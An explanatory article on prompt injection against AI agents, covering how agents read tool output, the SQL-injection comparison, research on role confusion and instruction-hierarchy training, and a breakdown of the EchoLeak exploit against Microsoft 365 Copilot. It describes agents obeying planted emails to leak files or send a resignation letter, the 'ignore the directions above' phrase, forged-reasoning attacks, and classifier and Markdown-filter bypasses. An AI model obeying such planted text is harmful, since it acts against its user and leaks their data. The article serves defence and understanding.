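# Prompt injection and the security of AI agents, and how the risk is explained to the public

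## How an AI agent works and how hostile text reaches it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A third party places text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or exploit a programming mistake. The attack began to matter to ordinary users when companies connected language models to mailboxes, browsers and files, because a model with those connections reads a lot of text written by strangers and can act on it.

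### What the model reads, and in what order

A language model takes in text and produces text. It handles both as tokens, short chunks of roughly four characters or three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. All the text the model can refer to when producing its next output must fit into its context window, a single sequence of tokens. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, compares this to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model learned from in training. Most current Claude models accept a million tokens, according to Anthropic. That is about 2,500 pages, based on the figure of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, and a hostile sentence might take up thirty of those tokens.

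The window begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions from the application's developer, which the user normally doesn't see. The user's request comes next. A plain chatbot's window contains little else, but an AI agent's contains more because the agent has tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and the values to use with it (send an email, to this address, with this text). Ordinary software around the model then carries out the request. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", settled on a definition of agents built on large language models (LLMs) in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

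*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works. The software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it outputs a request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt nearly fills the context window, the software replaces the history with a shorter version.

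He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of how to train agents against injection, put the same thing in notation. At step *t* the model works from the context

$$H_t = (s,\ t_u,\ a_{1:t-1},\ o_{1:t-1})$$

where *s* is the system prompt, *t_u* the user's task, the *a*'s are the model's own earlier actions and the *o*'s are observations, meaning whatever the tools have returned. The system prompt and the task come from people the agent ought to obey. The observations can come from anywhere. They are untrusted content: someone other than the user or the developer could have written them. All of it nevertheless sits in one sequence. Codex does give each item in its opening prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), but Bolin describes the role as an indication of how much weight the item should have, which leaves it to the model to apply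 the weighting correctly. Models do not do so reliably, and an instruction inside an observation can win.

### A hostile email in the inbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the unread mail. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in the company's web browser, uses this case as its hypothetical example. With a few details added, the context window fills in this order:

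1. The system prompt and the descriptions of the tools, here one for listing messages, one for searching them and one for sending.
2. The user's request for a summary of the unread mail.
3. The model's first tool call, which asks for the unread messages.
4. The result, the text of twelve emails. Eleven are ordinary. One contains a sentence addressed to whatever AI assistant is processing the mailbox, telling it to find the user's tax documents and forward them to an outside address.
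5. The model's next output.

The agent has made no mistake when the twelve emails arrive, since it had to read the hostile one to summarise it. The trouble can start with the model's next output. If all goes well, the model treats the hostile sentence as part of the email's content and reports, perhaps, that one message asks for tax documents. If the attack works, the model writes a tool call that searches for tax returns. The software runs the search, the returns enter the context window, and another call emails them out. The software handles these calls like any others because the model wrote them all in the proper form. The agent may then finish its work and give the user the summary they asked for.

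An injection can also have less conspicuous effects. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that it can change the values in a tool call as well as the choice of tool, so that an email the user did want to send could go to a different recipient, and that it can affect how the model interprets later results. An agent that has ignored the injected sentence is still at risk, because the email containing it stays in the context window. As He and colleagues note, one contaminated observation contaminates every context after it.

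A language model trained to attack OpenAI's browser agent found a working attack of this sort. It planted an email in a test inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. An illustration in The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* shows the instructions below the email signature. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the planted text as authoritative, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI then used the attack to harden the agent.

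### Who attacks whom

In both of these email cases, the user is the victim. The injection is indirect because the attacker plants text for the model to read rather than talking to it directly. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), written for the general public, describes the attacker as a third party "that is not the user and not the AI". In one of its examples, the text of an apartment listing gets an agent to recommend that apartment regardless of the user's criteria. In another, an email gets an agent to hand over bank statements.

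In a direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model. For example, a visitor to a shop's website might attack the shop by typing a message that makes its support chatbot abandon its job and print the shop's confidential system prompt. A jailbreak also involves typing something devious into a chat box, but it targets the rules that the model's maker trained into it, such as the rule against explaining how to build a bomb. Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his test, which is that an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

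The distinction matters because the two attacks call for different responses. A model facing a jailbreak only needs to refuse, as He and colleagues observe, because the user's request is itself harmful. In the inbox example, the user's request is innocent. If the agent stops when it reads the hostile email, it protects the tax documents but leaves the user without a summary, and anyone who can send an email could stop the agent whenever they liked. The agent has to ignore the one hostile sentence and keep using the text around it.

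### The first demonstrations, in 2023

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. Until then, researchers had assumed that a model's attacker was the person typing to it. The team built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, with tools to search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. The tools returned material the researchers had prepared, and the assistant had no access to real systems.

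In this mock-up, an incoming email made the assistant look through the address book and send the hostile text to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read it, making the text a computer worm written in ordinary language. In another run, the injection made the assistant save part of the attack to its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from its notes, which put it back under the attacker's control. As a harmless sign that the attack had worked, the assistant answered in a pirate accent.

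The researchers also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could, with the user's permission, read whatever page was open in the Edge browser. They manipulated the chatbot into acting against its user by placing text on the page that the model could read but the user couldn't see. In one session, they used this hidden text to instruct Bing Chat to learn the user's real name and to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but they didn't suggest how. Bing Chat asked about the user's plans for the next day, then about the user's work. When the user, played by a researcher, claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether the articles appeared under a pen name. Later it pressed the user to follow a link. Other hidden texts made it summarize its search results incorrectly, avoid *The New York Times* as a source, and deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

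At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed in a jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it arrived through a web page. An indirect injection can therefore carry a jailbreak past a filter that checks only what the user types. GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, was harder to attack. Injections in the comments of a software package could affect Copilot's suggestions, but they were much less effective inside larger programs.

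Greshake and colleagues presented working examples but measured no success rates, and for Bing Chat they used files on their own machines to avoid poisoning the public web. The examples show that the attack took little skill. Many of the prompts worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to make that point. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but conceded that it was unclear whether this counted as a new vulnerability, since everyone already knew that prompts could steer a model.

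The public learned about the attack mostly through one example, a doctored Wikipedia page on Einstein. VICE explained that such a page could turn a chatbot against anyone who asked about him, and made clear that the researchers had first shown this on mocked-up applications. Willison (2023), reacting to the Bing Chat demonstration, called having chatbots consume arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

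### What changes when the model can act

Bing Chat could mostly only produce text, so users would lose a password or catch a virus only if they believed what it said and clicked or typed something. An agent with tools can cause harm without the user's cooperation. It can send emails, make purchases, delete files or run programs, and *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the effects can persist after the agent has finished. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger put up a web page containing instructions to download and launch a program. Anthropic's demonstration agent, which could operate a computer, followed them. Willison described the attack as pretty much the simplest thing that could work.

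*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, finds that benchmark tests have already produced unauthorised tool use, leaks of private data and unintended changes to the systems that agents work on. The harms fall into four kinds:

- Data theft: the agent sends private data out to the attacker, which security specialists call exfiltration.
- Unwanted actions: the agent resigns, pays, deletes or installs something without the user having asked.
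- Altered memory: the attacker's text ends up in the agent's long-term notes and comes back in later sessions.
- Corrupted answers: the user gets a false summary or a slanted recommendation.

Data theft requires a combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Prompt injection*, his running series of posts.

Corrupted answers may be the hardest harm on the list to notice, though they sound like the mildest. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an assistant running on GPT-5 help users, simulated by language models, choose among three options. In the attack, the provider of one option added instructions to its own page telling the assistant to keep that option in focus, connect it with what the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The rate at which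 users accepted that option rose by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three test environments. Because the users were simulated, the size of the effect on people is unknown. The provider never saw the user's private data, and the attack required neither extra permissions nor a false claim about the product, so a security system had no forbidden action to block.

For harms that do involve an action, developers commonly use sandboxes and approval prompts to contain them. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse the agent's next action, typically before it sends an email or completes a purchase. Either can have gaps. For example, Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies only to Codex's own command-line tool. Users often add other tools through the Model Context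 Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside tools and data sources to a language model, and those tools have to enforce their own limits.

Researchers compare attacks and defences by the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. A rate measured for one attack, model and task is a poor guide to others. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that used a businesslike email about staff restructuring. It worked in half of the tests when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails about a new-employee process. Willison (2026) reported on a public contest in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from an agent by emailing it. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against revealing credentials or running commands on instructions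 received by email, and 6,000 attempts failed to extract the secret. OpenAI likewise finds that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail. But an attacker who emails a million people still gets a thousand victims if one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

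## The comparison with SQL injection and why its cure does not carry over

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, on Twitter. He asked it to translate a text from English into French, but the text was an instruction to ignore the directions above and print a silly boast. GPT-3 printed the boast. Goodside then added a warning to his prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and that it must not follow them, but GPT-3 printed the boast again.

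The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the trick and argued that it was a security exploit. Programmers were already building software on GPT-3 by joining a customer's text to a prompt they had prepared, so anyone who could type into the product could try to take it over. He found that a similar injection made GPT-3 print the instructions in a translation prompt. Within days, strangers got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot to recite its instructions and threaten the president. The bot used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work.

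Willison was not the first to use the name or notice the weakness. He later credited the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had asked on 13 May 2022 whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "the equivalent of sql injection". Ten days earlier, Jon Cefalu of the AI company Preamble had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes, and Preamble kept quiet until 22 September. Its team had submitted a paper, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), a week before Willison's post. Cefalu claimed the discovery in a reader's comment under *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (Schneier, 2022). In *Exploring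 Prompt Injection Attacks*, Selvi (2022) credited first Cefalu for the private report, then Goodside for making the attack public.

The comparison with SQL injection spread along with the name. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) opened with it four days after Willison's post and explained that many exploits depend on getting a system to treat a user's data as an instruction. That describes well what the two attacks have in common. But readers who know that SQL injection has a cure may expect prompt injection to have one too.

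### SQL injection and the parameterised query

SQL is the language in which most programs put questions to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by username. The programmer writes the beginning and end of a command, and the program puts whatever the visitor types in the middle. If the visitor types *maria*, the database receives this:

```
select * from users where username = 'maria'
```

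The quotation marks show where the name starts and stops. An attacker can type a quotation mark too. If the attacker enters `' or '1'='1` as a username, the finished command looks like this:

```
select * from users where username = '' or '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the name early, so the rest of the text becomes part of the command. The database now looks for every customer whose name is blank or for whom 1 equals 1, and since 1 always equals 1, it returns the whole list. In Willison's own example, the injected text deletes the table.

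The cure is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and hands over the visitor's text separately:

```
select * from users where username = ?
```

The structure of the command is now fixed. Whatever the visitor types can only replace the question mark, as a value to compare with the usernames. The database searches for a customer whose username is the attacker's entire text, including the quotation marks, and finds nobody. No text in that position can become a command, so the method doesn't need to recognise attacks and works equally well against ones nobody has thought of yet.

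Willison hoped OpenAI would offer a similar way to send GPT-3 instructions in one field and data in another, with the model treating the two differently, but he said he had no idea how feasible this was. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had separate fields for "instruction" and "input", and that injections in the input field still worked. Four days after his post naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no reliable answer to this one. In April 2023 he added to the original post that such "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

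### Two fields, one sequence

To see why a second field doesn't help, it is enough to follow what happens to it. The software around the model puts a role label (system, user or tool) in front of the field's contents and adds them to the context window with everything else. The labels are tokens in that sequence like any others, and the model computes a probability for each possible next token from all of them together:

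$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

The *x*'s include labels, the user's words and the attacker's words. The model has no separate step, as a database does, for working out which part of its input is the command. It has learned in training that text after a user label should usually be followed and text after a tool label usually shouldn't, and only this learned tendency separates the two kinds of text.

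*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts how the labels were improvised over time. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so it might answer a sum with another sum. People got useful answers by writing the prompt as a dialogue, with "User:" and "Assistant:" in front of the turns. ChatGPT turned this convention into special markers that software inserts and users cannot type. Providers later added the tool label to return the results of simple function calls, and agents now receive everything from the outside world through it.

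Providers protect the markers. If a user types one into the chat box, the software can break it up into ordinary characters, much as a well-written database program neutralises a stray quotation mark. That would be enough with SQL, because an attacker who cannot close the quotation cannot get their text run as a command. But a language model may follow a hostile sentence even when it stays inside text correctly labelled as tool output.

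Goodside ran into this problem the day after his first posts, when he proposed putting the text to be translated inside quotation marks in a strict data format. Brian Mastenbrook soon found an input that appeared to get around it by imitating a finished translation followed by a new request. Someone else suggested using a second prompt to check for injection. Marco Buono replied with an injection that included an extra line aimed at the detector, which then failed to flag it.

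### The British warning

The strongest official objection to the comparison came on 8 December 2025 from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency. David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for security professionals. He had noticed that many of those with experience of web applications assumed prompt injection was the same kind of problem as SQL injection, and he worries that they will look for the same kind of fix.

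David C grants that prompt injection resembles SQL injection. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate's data then acts as an instruction, as in SQL injection. But databases already treat instructions and data differently, and the cure for SQL injection enforces that difference. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions, marking the data sections and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

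He therefore tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and developers not to rely on blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword them in endless ways. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool. His main advice is to use ordinary software to limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early ones may show up in the logs.

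A headline from the security vendor ThreatDown, *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, attributed the comparison to the agency two years earlier. The article told readers that the attack was "not very different" from SQL attacks. The NCSC's posts of 30 August 2023 don't say this. David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* mentions SQL injection only as a contrast, a well-known problem that engineers understand and now seldom see, and already says that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology". Its example is a bank's assistant that reads a customer's transactions, follows an instruction hidden in a payment reference and sends the customer's money to the attacker. Martin R's companion post, *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, doesn't mention SQL. It says that no failsafe measure exists and advises putting fixed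 rules on top of the model to block damaging actions. The agency changed its emphasis more than its view between 2023 and 2025.

The comparison may be "dangerous" because it misleads developers about the remedy, which is the part they act on, but it is still useful for explaining the cause of the attack and the history of neglect. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, took the warning seriously but argued that developers can still learn from the defence against SQL injection. David C also draws on that history. He says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites but few of those sites had dealt with the risk. Better defaults took a decade of breaches to arrive, and he fears that companies will repeat the pattern as they add language models to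 most of their applications.

The comparison also never worked well outside the profession. Willison had expected the name "prompt injection" to explain itself, but many people had never heard of SQL injection, and he thinks this is why people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking.

### The confused deputy

David C proposes another comparison from computer security, the confused deputy. In this kind of attack, someone who lacks certain privileges tricks a program that has them into using them on the attacker's behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

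Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler recorded statistics on its own use in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer learned the name of the billing file and entered that. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write to the file and let it overwrite the billing records.

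The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but in Hardy's account the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and "no way to keep them apart". The engineers first tried a command that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred the capability, a kind of key that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer would send a key with the request, and the compiler would use that key for the customer's output and its own key for the statistics. A customer without a key to the billing file could not make the compiler write to it by naming it.

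An email agent closely fits Hardy's story. It holds its user's authority over the mailbox, and a stranger without that authority can get the agent to exercise it by sending the user an email. But the agent can't be repaired where Hardy's compiler could. In the compiler, one piece of code writes the statistics and another writes the debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right key to each. A language model's tool call doesn't come with a record of which sentence in the context window prompted it. This is what David C means by "inherently confusable deputy". Software around the model can still restrict what a confused model can do, and he passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes text from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

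### Role confusion

David C explains how the technology works in general, but not what goes wrong inside a model when an injection succeeds. The model might detect that a sentence came from a web page and obey it anyway, or it might fail to detect where the sentence came from. Ye and colleagues tried to determine which happens in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

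They needed a way to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. As a model processes each token it produces a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The researchers took ordinary passages from the web, wrapped copies of each passage in five different labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the hidden state which label a token had been under. The words were identical in all five copies, so the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. For the model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), they define the score of a token *t* with hidden state *h_t* as

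$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{CoT} \mid h_t)$$

and they define "Userness" and "Toolness" in the same way.

Next they applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% on CoTness, and the user's and assistant's text scored close to zero. When they removed all the labels, the reasoning should have lost its score, but it stayed at 83%. Finally they labelled the whole conversation as user text, and the reasoning still scored 85% for CoTness and only 2% for Userness. Writing that sounded like reasoning, with phrases such as "The user wants", had the same internal effect as a reasoning label and outweighed a label that contradicted it.

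When an agent reads a hostile web page, text that sounds like a user's message appears under a tool label. The researchers reproduced this situation with 200 real conversations and four models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B). The user-style text kept a Userness of 76–88% under the tool label, and its Toolness never went above 20%.

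To test whether this affects behaviour, they built an attack that exploits it, called CoT Forgery. A model normally relies on its own earlier reasoning, so the attack uses another model to write fake reasoning, in the target's style, that concludes the request is allowed. They tested six OpenAI models: the two gpt-oss models, o4-mini, and three sizes of GPT-5. On 313 harmful requests, plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0–4% of the time. With forged reasoning, the success rate was above 80% for gpt-oss and o4-mini and 17–52% for the GPT-5 models. These attacks were jailbreaks, since they came from the user. A second test put the forgery on a web page that an agent had to summarise while it had access to a file of secrets. An ordinary injected command extracted the file in 26% of attempts on gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% on the other models. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to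 56–70%.

The quality of the forged arguments made little difference. One justification was that the model could help with making cocaine because the user was wearing a green shirt. Absurd justifications like this succeeded 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%. Style mattered much more. When another model reworded each forgery to keep the argument but remove the phrasing typical of the target's reasoning, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. The rewording also lowered the forgeries' average CoTness in the probe readings from 79% to 29%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning.

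That fall from 61% to 10% is the study's best-known result, but it is easy to misreport because the reworded text was fake reasoning, not the kind of command that an attacker usually hides in an email. Users have no uniform style to remove, so the researchers had to test ordinary injections differently. They put the same command, an order to send off the file of secrets, into 212 templates with different surrounding text. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time where its Userness was lowest and 70% where it was highest. About a quarter of the templates stated that the text that followed came from the user, and these made up all of the top 5% by Userness. The evidence for ordinary injections is therefore a strong correlation across different wordings of the surrounding text, while the evidence for forged reasoning also includes the rewording experiment.

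The probes also bear on why system prompts become less effective as they get longer. The model represented tokens less as system text the further they were from the start of the sequence, and inserting system labels did not change this.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist known injections mainly because they have memorised what attacks look like. A model that has learned to be suspicious of requests to upload secret files has to be suspicious of such requests from its own user too, whereas one that perceived roles correctly could ignore a command in a web page however it was phrased. In their plain-language account of the work, Ye and colleagues add that the leading closed models now mostly withstand forged reasoning, but seem to do so by distrusting reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. The confusion about roles behind the attack may therefore remain. The probes have not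 settled this, because they need access to a model's internals and the researchers applied them only to the four mid-sized models.

Willison (2026) recommended the plain-language account to his readers and summed up the bad news as confirmation that it was "not possible" for models to tell privileged text from untrusted text. The study supports the narrower claim that the models it examined do this badly, and it lists as an open question how design and training could make them do it well.

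### Training models to rank their sources

In 2024, OpenAI began trying to train language models to rank instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the day to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. It proposed training them to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over anything from tools.

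The training used two kinds of example. In the first, the researchers split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the request whole. This teaches it to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit with the higher ones. In the second, they planted a hostile instruction and trained the model to answer as it would have without that instruction. For web browsing, they trained a separate model to write injections and rewarded it for the ones that worked. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted many more attacks, including kinds left out of its training, but it also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. The researchers expected the model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

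Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's newer version, which has four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. They state the rule in terms of sets. Let $B_0$ contain every possible response, and let $C_i$ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th rank, counting from the top. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

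Each rank of instruction narrows the choices left by the ranks above it, and the model ignores any instruction that would leave no choice. Taken literally, this rule doesn't protect agents from every injected instruction. If a user asks an agent to summarise their mail, an email could tell it to do that and also forward a tax return. The user's request doesn't rule this out, so the agent would follow the email. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this problem by having the model ignore every instruction it met while browsing or using tools.

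Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word, while an attacking model repeatedly revised its messages against the current version of GPT-5-Mini. Short programs scored the responses, to avoid relying on another model's judgement. GPT-5-Mini's score on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%.

That set of attacks was fixed in advance. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the model and refine their attempts, with a bounty for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% against the retrained model, and 7.1% when a second model checked the retrained model's responses, although they made more attempts per task on average in the last two cases. An attacking model trained against the improved version also kept getting better at beating it. If Ye and colleagues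 are right about memorisation, we would expect a model to score perfectly on fixed attacks but still fail sometimes against persistent people. This pattern doesn't prove them right, because a model that distinguishes roles imperfectly could also produce it. The human test also used the simple tasks from training, so its success rates don't carry over to an agent with access to a mailbox.

Ranking instructions by authority gets harder as the number of sources grows. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested thirteen models on conflicts among many levels of authority, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% right. GPT-5.4 got 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the training to five levels and treats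 violations as more serious when they override a higher level.

The training can also help attackers. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to respect ranks gives more weight to any text with a high rank. This includes a stranger's text that the software around the model has labelled as privileged by mistake.

### How far the weakness is endemic

Doctors call a disease endemic when it is always present in a population, at a high or low level. Whether the word fits prompt injection depends on which part of the argument we consider.

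Current language models cannot guarantee protection against prompt injection because they read instructions and data in one sequence and process both in the same way. Nothing in them separates the two as the question mark does in a parameterised query. This part of David C's argument holds however well a model is trained. It does not show how often attacks succeed, because a model with no enforced boundary between instructions and data can still keep them apart nearly all the time.

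How often it does so depends on training, as does most of what Ye and colleagues found. The labels were there in the sequence, but the models had learned to rely on style instead. Different training might teach them to rely on the labels. Wallace and colleagues suggested changing the architecture to mark each message's rank in the numerical form the model receives, and other researchers have since tried versions of this. An attacker could not forge such a mark by changing the wording, but the model would still have to learn how much weight to give it. The mark would therefore be a better cue than the labels, but it would not guarantee that the model follows the ranking.

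Another part of the difficulty is that people want agents to act on what they read, whereas a database never needs to execute a username as a command. A user may ask an agent to do whatever the plumber's email says needs doing before Tuesday. Even on an ordinary website, as Wallace and colleagues note, the words "click here" above a match score can be an instruction worth following. A model that never let outside text influence its actions would be safe from injection but of little use as an agent. Even a model that could always identify the source of its text would still have to judge which of a stranger's suggestions served the user, and it could judge wrongly.

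Better training can therefore make the weakness rare, and the fall from 36.2% to 11.7% in OpenAI's test is a step in that direction, but nothing so far suggests that training can remove it. SQL injection is rare now because a developer who finds a faulty query can replace it with a parameterised one and know that this hole is closed. After training a model against a prompt injection, the developer still doesn't know whether a different wording will work.

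## EchoLeak: one email that could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, leak a company's private data to the sender. A change of wording was enough to get the email past Copilot's first defence. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Aim told Microsoft privately and published the details on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had repaired the flaw.

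Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the researchers bypassed four protections in turn. Copilot answered only a company's own staff, so the attacker needed an employee's question to trigger the attack.

### From the inbox to the context window

Microsoft checked incoming text with a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block an input. It would probably have blocked an email that ordered Copilot to ignore its instructions. The researchers worded their instructions as a request to the recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, because an injection can be about any subject and in any tone or language.

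Copilot still had to read the email. It doesn't keep a whole mailbox in its context window. When a user asks a question, it searches their mail, files and Teams chats and adds the most relevant material to the window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Many such systems search by similarity. A model called an encoder turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The system then compares the list *u* for the question with the list *v* for each stored piece, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

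$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The pieces with the highest scores go to the language model.

An email on one subject scores well only for questions about that subject, so the researchers wrote a very long email that a retrieval system would cut into pieces. Each part began as a guide to something employees often ask about, such as leave of absence or onboarding new staff, and then repeated the same instructions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

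The team had considered a subtler version, in which random changes to the characters would spread copies of one text across the encoder's range. With one of OpenAI's encoders, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the score for two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. But the researchers didn't know which encoder Copilot used, or even whether it searched this way, so they used the headings instead. The headings did get Copilot to retrieve the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

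The email was now in the context window with the company's own material. It contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it into a web address. That information could come from the conversation so far, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, or the details of the user and organisation loaded at the start.

### How an image carries data out

Copilot couldn't send an email on its own, but it could write an answer for the user's browser to display. It wrote its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation for formatting. Markdown has two main ways to write a link:

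```
[staff handbook](address)

[staff handbook][ref]
[ref]: address
```

Both forms of the link appear on the screen as the words "staff handbook". Microsoft's filter was meant to remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the first form. The researchers used the second, with an address on their own server that ended in the stolen data. If the user clicked the link, the browser would request that address, and the server would record it, including the data.

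An image removes the need for a click. In Markdown, an image is written like a link with an exclamation mark in front, and the browser fetches it as soon as it displays the answer. If the image's address ends in "salary-84000", the browser sends the salary to the attacker's server when it requests the image, even if no such image exists. The filter also missed images written in the second form.

Security researchers had known about this use of images for two years. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Johann Rehberger traces it to his own attack on Bing Chat and a post by Roman Samoilenko, both from 2023. He says Microsoft was the first company to fix the problem, and many other chatbot makers later had to do the same.

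Copilot had another protection against it, a content security policy. With such a policy, a website gives the browser a list of the domains from which a page may load images, scripts or other material. Copilot's list for images had about thirty entries, mostly Microsoft's own domains. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, so the browser blocked the image.

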